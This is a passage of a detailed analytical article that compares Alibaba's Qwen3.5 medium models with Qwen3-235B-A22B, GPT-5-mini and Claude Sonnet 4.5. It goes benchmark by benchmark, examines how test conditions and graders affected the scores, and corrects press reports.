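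The corrections can explain only part of the gain. Even if the older model had scored 100 on the airline tasks, its average would have been 72.5, below the 35B-A3B's 81.2.

A similar doubt applies to the scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions. The older model's 18.2 covers only the questions without images, because it cannot process images. Qwen does not specify whether the 35B-A3B's 22.4 covers the same questions.

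### Results on text

The table lists every text benchmark on which Qwen gives scores for both models, with the 35B-A3B's score first.

| Subject | 35B-A3B ahead | Qwen3-235B-A22B ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | IFBench 70.2 / 51.7; MultiChallenge 60.0 / 50.2; IFEval 91.9 / 87.8 | None |
| Tools and planning | TAU2-Bench 81.2 / 58.5; BFCL-V4 67.3 / 54.8; DeepPlanning 22.8 / 17.1; VITA-Bench 31.9 / 31.6 | None |
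| Science and mathematics | HLE 22.4 / 18.2; HMMT February 2025 89.0 / 85.1; GPQA Diamond 84.2 / 81.1 | HMMT November 2025 89.2 / 89.5 |
| Many languages | PolyMATH 64.4 / 60.1; MAXIFE 86.6 / 83.2; MMLU-ProX 81.0 / 77.9; MMMLU 85.2 / 83.4; NOVA-63 57.1 / 55.4; Global PIQA 86.6 / 85.7; WMT24++ 76.3 / 75.8 | INCLUDE 79.7 / 81.0 |
| Long texts | LongBench v2 59.0 / 54.8 | AA-LCR 58.5 / 60.0 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro 85.3 / 84.4 | C-Eval 90.2 / 92.1; SuperGPQA 63.4 / 64.9; MMLU-Redux 93.3 / 93.8 |
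| Programming | OJBench 36.0 / 32.7 | CodeForces 2028 / 2146; FullStackBench Chinese 55.0 / 63.1; FullStackBench English 58.1 / 61.1; LiveCodeBench v6 74.6 / 75.1 |

Seven of the 30 differences are smaller than one point and mean little. Of the rest, the 35B-A3B wins 16 and loses seven.

IFEval and IFBench give instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count, but IFBench uses less familiar ones. The older model scored 36 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval, while the 35B-A3B scored 22 points lower. The older model's gap suggests that it had learned common kinds of instruction much better than the general skill of following instructions. The 12.5-point gain on BFCL-V4, which tests whether a model calls the right software functions with the right arguments, is also far too large to be due to chance.

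The gain in science is less certain. On GPQA Diamond, 3.1 points is only about six more correct answers, and a different set of questions of the same size could easily shift a score by two or three points. The loss in knowledge is small but probably real. The older model scored 1.5 points higher on SuperGPQA, which has more than 26,000 questions from 285 academic subjects, so it got about 400 more of them right.

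The older model leads by 118 rating points on CodeForces. If the ratings work as they do in chess, it would beat the newer one about two times in three. On FullStackBench, a collection of practical programming exercises, the 35B-A3B scores three points lower than the older model in English and eight lower in Chinese. Its smaller size is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the larger 122B-A10B also scores below the older model on CodeForces (2100) and on the Chinese exercises (58.7), as does the 27B. Something in the newer models' training seems to have slightly lowered their scores on these tests.

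These programming tests are contest problems and exercises. Qwen gives no scores for the older model on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2, which both test multi-step jobs, or on any of the five web-search tests. Judging by its gains on other agent benchmarks, the 35B-A3B would probably have scored higher on most of these, so its lead may be larger than the table shows.

The 35B-A3B scores slightly lower than the older Qwen3-235B-A22B on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. Having fewer full-attention layers, which might be expected to hurt performance on long texts, is evidently not the reason, because the 27B and the 122B-A10B have the same proportion of these layers and score 66.1 and 66.9, at least six points above the older model.

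### Results on images and video

For images, the card's column again mostly contains scores for the Thinking version, here of Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, but the AndroidWorld and ScreenSpot Pro scores match the Instruct version. Qwen tested the 35B-A3B with and without code execution on three benchmarks, and the table uses the lower scores, which come from the runs without it.

| Subject | 35B-A3B ahead | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B ahead |
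|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and puzzles | VlmsAreBlind 97.0 / 79.5; MathVision 83.9 / 74.6; BabyVision 29.6 / 22.2; MMMU-Pro 75.1 / 69.3; ZEROBench sub-questions 34.1 / 28.4; ZEROBench 8 / 4; DynaMath 85.0 / 82.8; MMMU 81.4 / 80.6; MathVista 86.2 / 85.8 | None |
| General questions | MMStar 81.9 / 78.7; RealWorldQA 84.1 / 81.3; MMBench 91.5 / 89.7; HallusionBench 67.9 / 66.7 | SimpleVQA 58.3 / 61.3 |
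| Documents and charts | CharXiv 77.5 / 66.1; OmniDocBench 89.3 / 84.5; OCRBench 91.0 / 87.5; AI2D 92.6 / 89.2; MMLongBench-Doc 59.5 / 56.2 | CC-OCR 80.7 / 81.5 |
| Space and location | LingoQA 79.2 / 66.8; ERQA 64.8 / 52.5; CountBench 97.8 / 93.7; Hypersim 13.1 / 11.0; nuScenes 14.6 / 13.9 | RefSpatialBench 63.5 / 69.9; RefCOCO 89.2 / 91.1; SUN RGB-D 33.4 / 34.9; EmbSpatialBench 83.1 / 84.3; ODinW-13 42.6 / 43.2 |
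| Video | LVBench 71.4 / 63.6; VideoMME without subtitles 82.5 / 79.0, with subtitles 86.6 / 83.8; MLVU 85.6 / 83.8; MMVU 72.3 / 71.1; VideoMMMU 80.4 / 80.0 | MVBench 74.8 / 75.2 |
| Operating computers and phones | OSWorld-Verified 54.5 / 38.1; AndroidWorld 71.1 / 63.7; ScreenSpot Pro 68.6 / 62.0 | None |
| Examining images with tools | TIR-Bench 38.0 / 29.8; V* 89.5 / 85.9 | None |
| Medicine | SLAKE 78.7 / 54.7; PMC-VQA 62.0 / 41.2; MedXpertQA-MM 61.4 / 47.6 | None |

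The 35B-A3B's lead is wider on visual tasks than on text. It is far better at reading scientific charts (CharXiv), operating a computer through its screen (OSWorld-Verified) and answering questions about medical images.

Five of the 35B-A3B's eight losses are on spatial tests. In RefSpatialBench, the model must point to a place described in words, and in RefCOCO it must draw a box around an object. ODinW-13 also requires boxes, and SUN RGB-D requires three-dimensional ones. The 35B-A3B does much better on ERQA and LingoQA, where it answers questions about scenes that a robot or self-driving car might encounter. It seems to have improved more at reasoning about a scene than at giving exact positions, although it also wins on Hypersim and nuScenes, which require three-dimensional boxes.

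One of the older models was a better choice for finding the exact positions of objects in images. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B scored 48.6 on ODinW-13 and 39.4 on SUN RGB-D, about six points above the 35B-A3B on each. It also scored 92.0 on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, and 93.7 on V* with tools, compared with 92.7 for the 35B-A3B, also with tools. If each test used the better score from the two older versions, the 35B-A3B would lose ten of the 45 comparisons instead of eight.

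### What could explain the gain

Alibaba attributes the smaller model's result to architecture, data quality and reinforcement learning. The Decoder treated this explanation as settled, calling the result "a clear sign" that the three matter more than size. Each could have contributed, but they affect the scores in different ways.

**Architecture** could plausibly account for a few points on most tests. In Qwen's later comparison of models with 25 billion parameters, the mixture of Gated DeltaNet and full attention averaged about four points more than full attention alone. That would help a small model catch up, but it would not obviously add 18.5 points on IFBench while knowledge scores fell. Scores can also rise a lot without a new design. The July 2025 update kept the older model's layers, experts and parameter count, but raised its score from 71.1 to 81.1 on GPQA Diamond and from 62.5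 to 83.9 on problems from the HMMT mathematics competition.

There is more evidence that better **data** helped than Alibaba gave in its announcement. In scores Qwen published, the base version of the 397B-A17B flagship, before reinforcement learning, got 57.96 on SuperGPQA, against 42.84 for the base version of Qwen3-235B-A22B. Reinforcement learning therefore cannot explain the jump. Size alone cannot either, because base models from three other developers, with between 355 billion and a trillion parameters, all scored between 43 and 45. Better data probably explains much of it, though the architecture also changed, and the flagship is larger than both models compared in this section.

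The quantity of data also changed, so "data quality" is too narrow a description. But the small model did not win by using more computation in pretraining, which is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens. To match the computation the older model used on its 36 trillion tokens, the 35B-A3B would have needed about 264 trillion tokens, and Qwen mentions only tens of trillions.

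**Reinforcement learning** best fits the pattern of gains. The largest were in following checkable instructions, serving simulated customers and operating a computer, all tasks that a model can attempt many times and be scored on. Qwen also gives it most of the credit, and The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight AI race is far from slowing down* reports that agent skills benefited most. The scale of this training seems to have grown a great deal. Qwen3-VL used only about 30,000 problems for the reasoning part of its reinforcement learning.

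Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, is a fourth possible cause that Alibaba doesn't list. Qwen distilled the smaller Qwen3 models in two steps. Each small model first trained on answers written by larger models. It then wrote its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities closer to those of the larger model. *Qwen3 Technical Report* concludes that for small models this gave better results than reinforcement learning, with less compute.

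Qwen has not disclosed whether it trained the 35B-A3B this way. If it did, the result would be much weaker evidence against "stacking parameters", because producing the small model would have required a large one.

### How much size still matters

Comparing the two models doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed, because Alibaba changed them all at once, along with the size. The Qwen3-VL family gives a rough estimate of the effect of size, since it includes a 30B-A3B model from the same generation as the 235B-A22B. The table gives the scores of the Thinking versions.

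| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Gain from size | Gain from new generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | 54.3 | 61.3 | 58.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| RefSpatialBench | 54.2 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| MathVision | 65.7 | 74.6 | 83.9 | 8.9 | 18.2 |
| CharXiv | 56.6 | 66.1 | 77.5 | 9.5 | 20.9 |
| ERQA | 45.3 | 52.5 | 64.8 | 7.2 | 19.5 |

On the three reasoning tests at the bottom, the new generation's changes in design and training were worth at least twice as much as a nearly eightfold increase in size. For recognising things and pointing to places, they were worth a little more than half as much. (The 35B-A3B is slightly larger than the 30B-A3B, which may account for a small part of its gain.)

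Size also helps within the new generation. The 122B-A10B has about 3.5 times as many parameters as the 35B-A3B and beats it on 36 of the 37 text benchmarks on the card, all except TAU2-Bench. So although Alibaba's result shows that a better method can outweigh a large difference in size, size still matters.

Separating the other causes would require training models of equal size that differ in known ways. The architecture, the data and the reinforcement learning each have an old and a new version, which makes eight combinations. Training all eight would show the average effect of each change and whether that effect depends on the other changes. For instance, reinforcement learning might achieve little unless earlier training has already taught the model enough.

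Eight full training runs would be very expensive, but Alibaba could learn a lot by applying the new reinforcement learning to the older 30B-A3B, which would cost less. Outsiders cannot do this because they have neither the training environments nor the data. They can compare the 35B-A3B with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a text model that, according to Qwen, has 48 layers and 128 experts. This comparison nearly removes the difference in size but cannot separate the effects of the other changes.

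### Stored facts

The 35B-A3B does well at reasoning but loses on most of the knowledge tests and on SimpleVQA, which asks short factual questions about pictures. A possible explanation is that a model can work out a sum or a proof in steps, reusing the same parameters, but can name an obscure bridge in a photograph only if training stored that fact in its parameters.

Scores on SimpleVQA across the Qwen3-VL family support this explanation:

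| | 2B | 4B | 8B | 30B-A3B | 32B | 235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 43.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 54.3 | 55.4 | 61.3 |
| Instruct | 40.7 | 48.0 | 50.2 | 52.7 | 56.9 | 63.0 |

The score rises with every increase in total size. Written reasoning makes little difference, and the largest model does slightly better without it. But on MathVision, reasoning raises that model's score from 66.5 to 74.6.

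It is harder to tell whether total or active parameters matter more for facts. Among the Thinking versions, the 30B-A3B is close to the dense 32B and far ahead of the dense 4B, which has a similar number of active parameters. This suggests that inactive experts store useful facts. Among the Instruct versions, however, the 30B-A3B falls about halfway between the dense 4B and 32B.

The Qwen3.5 models give clearer evidence that total size matters. Their SimpleVQA scores rise with total parameters, from 56.0 for the 27B to 58.3 for the 35B-A3B, 61.7 for the 122B-A10B and 67.1 for the 397B-A17B. The 27B uses nine times as many parameters per token as the 35B-A3B and beats it on most text benchmarks, but scores lower on SimpleVQA. However, these are only four models and one test, and the 27B beats the 35B-A3B on SuperGPQA, which also tests reasoning.

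Training also matters for factual knowledge, since the 35B-A3B beats the older 30B-A3B by four points on SimpleVQA. But it still scores below the older 235B-A22B, whose 61.3 the larger 122B-A10B matches. By this measure, the new generation needs about half as many parameters for the same factual knowledge, a much smaller reduction than Alibaba's headline comparison implies.

The difference matters less when a model can look things up. With search tools, the 35B-A3B's score on Humanity's Last Exam rises from 22.4 to 47.4. Without an internet connection or documents to search, the model has to rely on the knowledge stored in its 35 billion parameters.

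## The comparison with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5

According to Alibaba's own scores, the two larger open models beat GPT-5-mini on most tests, while the 35B-A3B roughly matches it on text and beats it on images. The claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5 is weaker. It holds for image questions and hard science questions, but Sonnet does better at fixing software and operating a computer, according to Anthropic's own published scores.

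### Text scores against two OpenAI models

OpenAI announced GPT-5-mini on 7 August 2025 in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), more than six months before the Qwen3.5 medium models came out. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5-mini's size. Alibaba's text table also includes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, which is the rival closest in size to the 122B-A10B.

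The twelve tests below run from the 122B-A10B's largest lead over GPT-5-mini to its largest deficit. All the scores come from Qwen.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5-mini | gpt-oss-120b | 122B-A10B | 27B | 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Complete a job by typing commands | 31.9 | 18.7 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 40.5 |
| BFCL-V4 | Call the right software functions | 55.5 | – | 72.2 | 68.5 | 67.3 |
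| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 48.1 | 41.1 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| TAU2-Bench | Serve simulated customers by a company's rules | 69.8 | – | 79.5 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Answer university questions that include images | 67.3 | – | 76.9 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer very hard science questions | 82.8 | 80.1 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 89.2 | 90.0 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 89.0 |
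| MMMLU | Answer questions on 57 subjects in many languages | 86.2 | 78.2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in software projects | 72.0 | 62.0 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 69.2 |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long documents | 68.0 | 50.7 | 66.9 | 66.1 | 58.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve programming contest problems | 80.5 | 82.7 | 78.9 | 80.7 | 74.6 |
| WMT24++ | Translate texts, in 55 languages | 80.7 | 74.4 | 78.3 | 77.6 | 76.3 |

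The 122B-A10B beats GPT-5-mini on 29 of the 37 text benchmarks, ties on one and loses on seven. The 27B wins on 29 and loses on eight, and the 35B-A3B wins on 23 and loses on 14.

The margins favour the 122B-A10B even more. It leads by over ten points on nine tests, seven of which require tools such as a web browser or a command line. GPT-5-mini leads by 60 rating points on CodeForces, but its largest lead on any other test is 2.4 points, on WMT24++.

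The medium models' lead on BFCL-V4 may be partly due to format. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) describes how hard it is to judge whether a function call is valid. Qwen reports only 63.1 on this test for GPT-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model, so even the 35B-A3B beats it. On TAU2-Bench, which also depends on calling functions correctly, GPT-5.2 scores 87.1 and beats all three medium models. OpenAI's models may score lower on BFCL-V4 than their general ability would suggest.

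Some of the largest leads are also on Chinese material. The 122B-A10B beats GPT-5-mini by 9.7 points on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, but by only 0.3 on MMLU-Redux, a comparable test in English. Its lead on web search is 20.4 points in Chinese and 15.7 in English. For someone who works only in English, the advantage is probably somewhat smaller than the full table suggests.

On SWE-bench Verified, the 27B and GPT-5-mini are effectively tied. They differ by 0.4 points, or two bugs out of 500, and running the same model twice could easily produce a larger difference.

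GPT-5-mini beats all three Qwen models on only five text tests: CodeForces, WMT24++, AA-LCR, OJBench and Global PIQA. On the last two, it leads the best Qwen model by at most 0.3 points. The evidence on long documents is mixed for the 35B-A3B, which trails GPT-5-mini by 9.5 points on AA-LCR but beats it by 59.0 to 56.8 on LongBench v2, the other long-text test.

The 35B-A3B also trails GPT-5-mini by 5.9 points on LiveCodeBench, 5.2 on the instruction-following test IFBench and 2.8 on SWE-bench Verified, but it leads on every test of web search or customer service. This is a strong result for a model with 3 billion active parameters, though "beats GPT-5-mini" describes the 27B and the 122B-A10B better.

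All three Qwen models do better against gpt-oss-120b, which has scores on 33 of the text tests. The 122B-A10B and the 27B each win 28, and the 35B-A3B wins 25. With tools, gpt-oss-120b's score on Humanity's Last Exam rises only from 14.9 to 19.0, while the 122B-A10B's rises from 25.3 to 47.5. But gpt-oss-120b beats all three on LiveCodeBench, OJBench and CodeForces, so it remained a good choice for self-contained programming problems.

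### GPT-5-mini on images, and OpenAI's own figures

Alibaba's image and video table includes GPT-5-mini scores for 35 benchmarks. The 122B-A10B and the 35B-A3B each beat GPT-5-mini on 34 of them, and the 27B beats it on 33. GPT-5-mini beats all three only on VideoMMMU, where models answer questions about educational videos, and it leads by 0.2 points.

These results look less one-sided beside the scores that OpenAI published when it released the model:

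| Test | GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's figure | GPT-5-mini, Alibaba's table | 122B-A10B | 27B | 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 16.7 | 19.4 | 25.3 | 24.3 | 22.4 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 89.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 69.2 |
| TAU2-Bench, average | 70.8 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
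| VideoMMMU | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 80.4 |
| MMMU | 81.6 | 79.0 | 83.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| CharXiv | 75.5 | 68.6 | 77.2 | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| MMMU-Pro | 74.1 | 67.3 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| ERQA | 62.9 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 64.8 |

Alibaba's table presents GPT-5-mini's text results fairly, and often slightly favorably. OpenAI's score on SWE-bench Verified covers only 477 of the 500 bugs, because the other 23 would not run on its systems. Counting those as failures would lower the score to 67.7.

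On image tests, Alibaba's scores for GPT-5-mini are mostly lower than OpenAI's own. On the chart test CharXiv, this may be because OpenAI let the model run Python code, but that does not explain the gaps of 6.8 points on MMMU-Pro and 8.9 on the robotics test ERQA. One possible cause is the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long GPT-5-mini reasons before answering. OpenAI used "high", while the default is "medium", and Alibaba does not say which setting it used.

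With OpenAI's figures, the 122B-A10B's lead on MMMU-Pro shrinks from 9.6 points to 2.8, and the other two models lead by about one point. GPT-5-mini overtakes the 122B-A10B and the 27B on ERQA, and moves 0.2 points ahead of the 35B-A3B on MMMU. The Qwen models are probably still better with images overall, since they also lead on many tests that OpenAI published no score for, but the true margin is likely smaller than Alibaba's table shows.

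Scores can also depend on the grader. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of earlier instructions in a conversation, another model grades the answers. OpenAI found that the standard grader often made mistakes and switched to a different one, under which GPT-5-mini scored 62.3. Alibaba's table lists 59.0 for GPT-5-mini and 61.5 for the 122B-A10B, with no mention of the grader, so the small lead is weak evidence that the 122B-A10B is better at this task.

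### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Alibaba's tables

Alibaba included Sonnet 4.5 only in the table of image and video tests. There, the 122B-A10B and the 35B-A3B each beat it on 35 of 36 benchmarks, and the 27B on 34. Sonnet beats all three only on OSWorld-Verified, where a model operates a computer through its screen. Sonnet scores 61.4, the 122B-A10B 58.0, the 27B 56.2 and the 35B-A3B 54.5.

The text table has no column for Sonnet 4.5, although scores were available, including the SWE-bench Verified score Anthropic published at the model's launch in September 2025. Eight days before publishing this table, Qwen had compared its flagship with Claude Opus 4.5 on text, and several of the Opus scores match Anthropic's, including 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified and 87.0 on GPQA Diamond. Qwen has not explained why it left Sonnet out.

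A few of Sonnet's image scores are hard to believe. Sonnet scores 12.8 on LingoQA in Alibaba's table, while Qwen reports 78.8 for Claude Opus 4.5. A 66-point gap between such closely related models suggests a fault in the test, such as scoring software that could not read Sonnet's answers. On RefSpatialBench, Sonnet scores 2.2 and GPT-5-mini 9.0, possibly because both gave coordinates in the wrong format.

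The results on ScreenSpot Pro, which tests how well a model locates a button or menu on a screen, are also puzzling. Sonnet scores 36.2 and the 122B-A10B scores 70.4, yet Sonnet does better on OSWorld-Verified, where it has to find buttons and menus in order to click them. The image size or answer format may have lowered Sonnet's score on ScreenSpot Pro.

Not every discrepancy is in Alibaba's favour. For MMMU-Pro, its table gives Sonnet 68.4, while Anthropic reports 63.4 without tools and 68.9 with them.

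### Anthropic's scores beside Alibaba's

Anthropic published a fuller set of results for Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026, as a baseline for its next model. They make a direct comparison possible on eight tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's figure | 122B-A10B | 27B | 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.2 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 51.0 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 40.5 |
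| OSWorld-Verified | 61.4 | 58.0 | 56.2 | 54.5 |
| MMMLU | 89.5 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 83.4 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.7 | 25.3 | 24.3 | 22.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 33.6 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 47.4 |
| MMMU-Pro without tools | 63.4 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 75.1 |

Each Qwen model wins four tests and loses four. Sonnet wins all three tests of long practical tasks, and the Qwen models win on hard academic questions. The weight each result deserves depends on how the two companies ran the tests.

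For SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a command line and a file editor, and averaged ten attempts at all 500 bugs. It also told the model to use its tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write its own tests first. This advice probably made little difference, since Anthropic reports that similar wording raised the later Sonnet 4.6's score only from 79.6 to 80.2.

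Qwen does not describe how it tested the medium models on SWE-bench Verified. But Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B*, the April 2026 announcement of a later model, describes nearly the same method as Anthropic's, with a command line, a file editor and a 200,000-token context window. It reports a score of 76.2% for the Qwen3.5 flagship, close to the 76.4% reported in February, so Qwen probably used a similar method both times. If so, the comparison is reasonably fair, and Sonnet fixed 24 more of the 500 bugs than the 27B did.

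Anthropic also reported 82.0 for Sonnet, but that score comes from a version of the test in which the model makes several attempts and a second program picks the best, so it is not comparable with Alibaba's scores.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the 122B-A10B is only 1.6 points behind Sonnet, or between one and two of the 89 tasks. Alibaba and Anthropic both seem to have used Terminus 2, a standard program that connects a model to the command line, but Anthropic kept the benchmark's own time limits. In April, Alibaba Cloud allowed three hours per task and reported the same score for the flagship, 52.5, that Qwen had reported in February. The medium models therefore probably had three hours too, which could have helped them on slow tasks. Even so, the 27B and the 35B-A3B are about ten points behind Sonnet.

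Alibaba's table lists the same OSWorld-Verified score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic reports. Anthropic allowed Sonnet up to 100 steps per task and averaged four runs. Alibaba doesn't state the step limit for its Qwen models, and a lower one would have put them at a disadvantage.

On GPQA Diamond, the 35B-A3B leads Sonnet by 0.8 points, which is less than two questions. That lead disappears if the 82% score that the research group Epoch AI lists for the hosted version is right. The 122B-A10B leads Sonnet by 3.2 points, or about six questions.

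The Qwen models have a clear lead on Humanity's Last Exam. The version with tools is harder to judge because the score also depends on the search engine and on how the software manages the pages it collects.

Sonnet probably also leads in customer service. Anthropic reports TAU2-Bench scores of 86.2 for the shop and 98.0 for the telephone company, but omits the airline because the benchmark's maintainers had not yet adopted the corrections to its rules. Sonnet would have to score below 59.4 on the airline for its average over all three to be lower than the 35B-A3B's 81.2. GPT-5-mini scored 60.0 on the airline in OpenAI's test. However, when Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.5, it gave the model extra instructions to address its known mistakes on the airline and telephone tasks, so the lead may partly reflect that help.

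VentureBeat advertised "Sonnet 4.5 performance" in its headline. That description is roughly true of the 122B-A10B, which scores higher than Sonnet on hard questions and a few points lower on practical tasks. It is misleading for the 35B-A3B, the model most people could run at home, which trails Sonnet by 8.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, 10.5 on Terminal-Bench 2 and 6.9 on OSWorld-Verified. Many customers bought Sonnet for the skills these benchmarks test. Anthropic introduced it as "the best coding model in the world" and the best at using computers.

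### The conditions behind Alibaba's scores

VentureBeat wrote that the Qwen3.5 medium models did well on "third-party benchmark tests". Alibaba ran the tests on its own models, though other organisations created most of them. For the rival models, it seems to have combined its own measurements with published figures. The test conditions affected some scores much more than others.

**Web search.** Qwen reports two BrowseComp scores for its flagship, each with a different method of making room in the context window. The model scored 69.0 when Qwen deleted the oldest tool results once the collected results reached a set length. On the same questions, it scored 9.6 points higher, 78.6, with a method that discards more of the history.

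The 27B and the 35B-A3B lead GPT-5-mini by 12.9 points on BrowseComp, so a difference in context handling could account for most of the lead. Qwen does not specify what GPT-5-mini did when its context window filled up. WideSearch is better evidence because Qwen used no such context deletion there. Its models still lead on that benchmark by 9.9 to 13.9 points, so their advantage in web search is probably real, though its size on BrowseComp is uncertain.

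Another weakness of search tests is that a model may find the benchmark's answers online. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6, the company lowered the model's BrowseComp score from 74.72 to 74.01 after an improved check found nine more solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways. Qwen mentions no such check, though the effect in Anthropic's case was small.

On CodeForces, GPT-5-mini scores 2160 and gpt-oss-120b 2157, while the best of the three Qwen models scores 2100. Qwen selected the problems itself, but the selection does not seem to have favored its models.

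GPT-5-mini's 30.6 on the English exercises in FullStackBench is the strangest score in the text table. It scores 35.2 on the Chinese ones. gpt-oss-120b gets 58.9 and 60.4, although GPT-5-mini beats it by ten points at fixing real bugs and nearly matches it on contest problems. A technical fault, such as answers that the marking program could not extract or run, is a much more likely cause than a real weakness on ordinary exercises. Qwen offers no explanation. Without the two FullStackBench results, the 122B-A10B beats GPT-5-mini on 27 of the remaining 35 results, and the 35B-A3B beats it on 21.

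MathVision tests mathematics with images. Qwen gave its own models one fixed prompt but tested the others with two and kept the higher score, which favours the other models. The 122B-A10B still scored 86.2, compared with 71.9 for GPT-5-mini and 71.1 for Sonnet.

**Code as an aid to vision.** Qwen ran its own models on three image tests both with and without code, but it gives only one score per test for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and doesn't specify whether they used code. The Qwen models lead even without code, so this doesn't affect the ranking. On TIR-Bench, for example, the 122B-A10B scores 42.5 without code, compared with 27.6 for Sonnet and 24.6 for GPT-5-mini.

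Alibaba published conflicting scores for an older model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, on two medical image tests. The later table lists 54.7 on SLAKE and 41.2 on PMC-VQA, but a table published eight days earlier listed 72.5 and 56.1. If the earlier scores are right, the 35B-A3B leads that model by about six points on the two tests, not the 20 or more in the later table. The same unexplained problem could have lowered other models' scores on these tests, including GPT-5-mini's 36.3 on PMC-VQA, so the rivals' medical scores are poor evidence of how they compare with Qwen's models.

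These faults mostly affect individual rows, and removing the doubtful rows would not put GPT-5-mini ahead overall. But the faults make the largest margins the least trustworthy, particularly those on FullStackBench, RefSpatialBench and the medical tests.

### Mistakes in press reports

The Decoder reported several scores under the wrong model's name:

| Published statement | Alibaba's table |
|---|---|
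| Sonnet 4.5 clearly leads in terminal coding with 49.4 | 49.4 is the 122B-A10B's score, and Sonnet has none |
| Sonnet 4.5 clearly leads in embodied reasoning with 64.7 | Sonnet scores 45.0 on ERQA, the lowest of six models, and the 35B-A3B leads with 64.8 |
| GPT-5-mini leads the HMMT mathematics test with 92.0 | GPT-5-mini scores 89.2, and 92.0 is the 27B's score |
| GPT-5-mini leads in multilingual knowledge with 90.0 | GPT-5-mini scores 86.2 on MMMLU, and the 122B-A10B scores 86.7 |

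The article appeared with Alibaba's launch chart, and its errors seem to come from matching numbers on the chart to the wrong models. Its other figures for the 122B-A10B are correct, including 72.2 on BFCL-V4 and 76.9 on MMMU-Pro. Ullah's separate account of the launch results gives scores above 90 on HMMT and in the mid-80s on GPQA Diamond, which agrees with Alibaba's table for the 122B-A10B and the 27B.

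All four mistakes made Qwen look worse than it did in Alibaba's table. The first conclusion is still right, since Anthropic's figures also put Sonnet ahead of the 122B-A10B on Terminal-Bench 2. But the difference is 1.6 points, too small to call a clear lead.

VentureBeat made a mistake in the other direction, writing that the 35B-A3B surpassed both GPT-5-mini and Sonnet 4.5 on MMMLU. It scores 85.2, below GPT-5-mini's 86.2 and the 89.5 that Anthropic reports for Sonnet. VentureBeat may have confused MMMLU with MMMU, a test that uses images, on which the 35B-A3B beats both, with 81.4 against 79.0 and 79.6. VentureBeat was right about MMMU-Pro. It also called the rivals "similarly-sized", which outsiders can't check because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the size of its model.

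### The newest rivals in February 2026

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, one week before the Qwen3.5 medium models appeared. It replaced Sonnet 4.5 as Anthropic's current mid-range model, at the same price. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 51 on its overall index, compared with 43 for Sonnet 4.5.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | 122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|
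| SWE-bench Verified | 77.2 | 79.6 | 72.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 51.0 | 59.1 | 49.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 61.4 | 72.5 | 58.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 83.4 | 89.9 | 86.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.7 | 33.2 | 25.3 |
| MMMU-Pro without tools | 63.4 | 74.5 | 76.9 |

The scores for both versions of Sonnet come from Anthropic. Sonnet 4.6 overtook the 122B-A10B on hard science questions and widened Sonnet's lead on practical jobs. The Qwen model stayed ahead on only one of these six tests, MMMU-Pro.

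One week is too short to prepare new comparisons, so Alibaba's use of the older model is understandable. But even on the day of the launch, "Sonnet 4.5 performance" did not mean equality with Anthropic's latest Sonnet. The strongest American models were even further ahead. Epoch AI dates the release of Claude Opus 4.6 to 5 February and that of GPT-5.2 to 11 December. Alibaba compared GPT-5.2 with its flagship rather than with the medium series, which is reasonable given the difference in size and price.

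### Why SWE-bench Verified became a poor test

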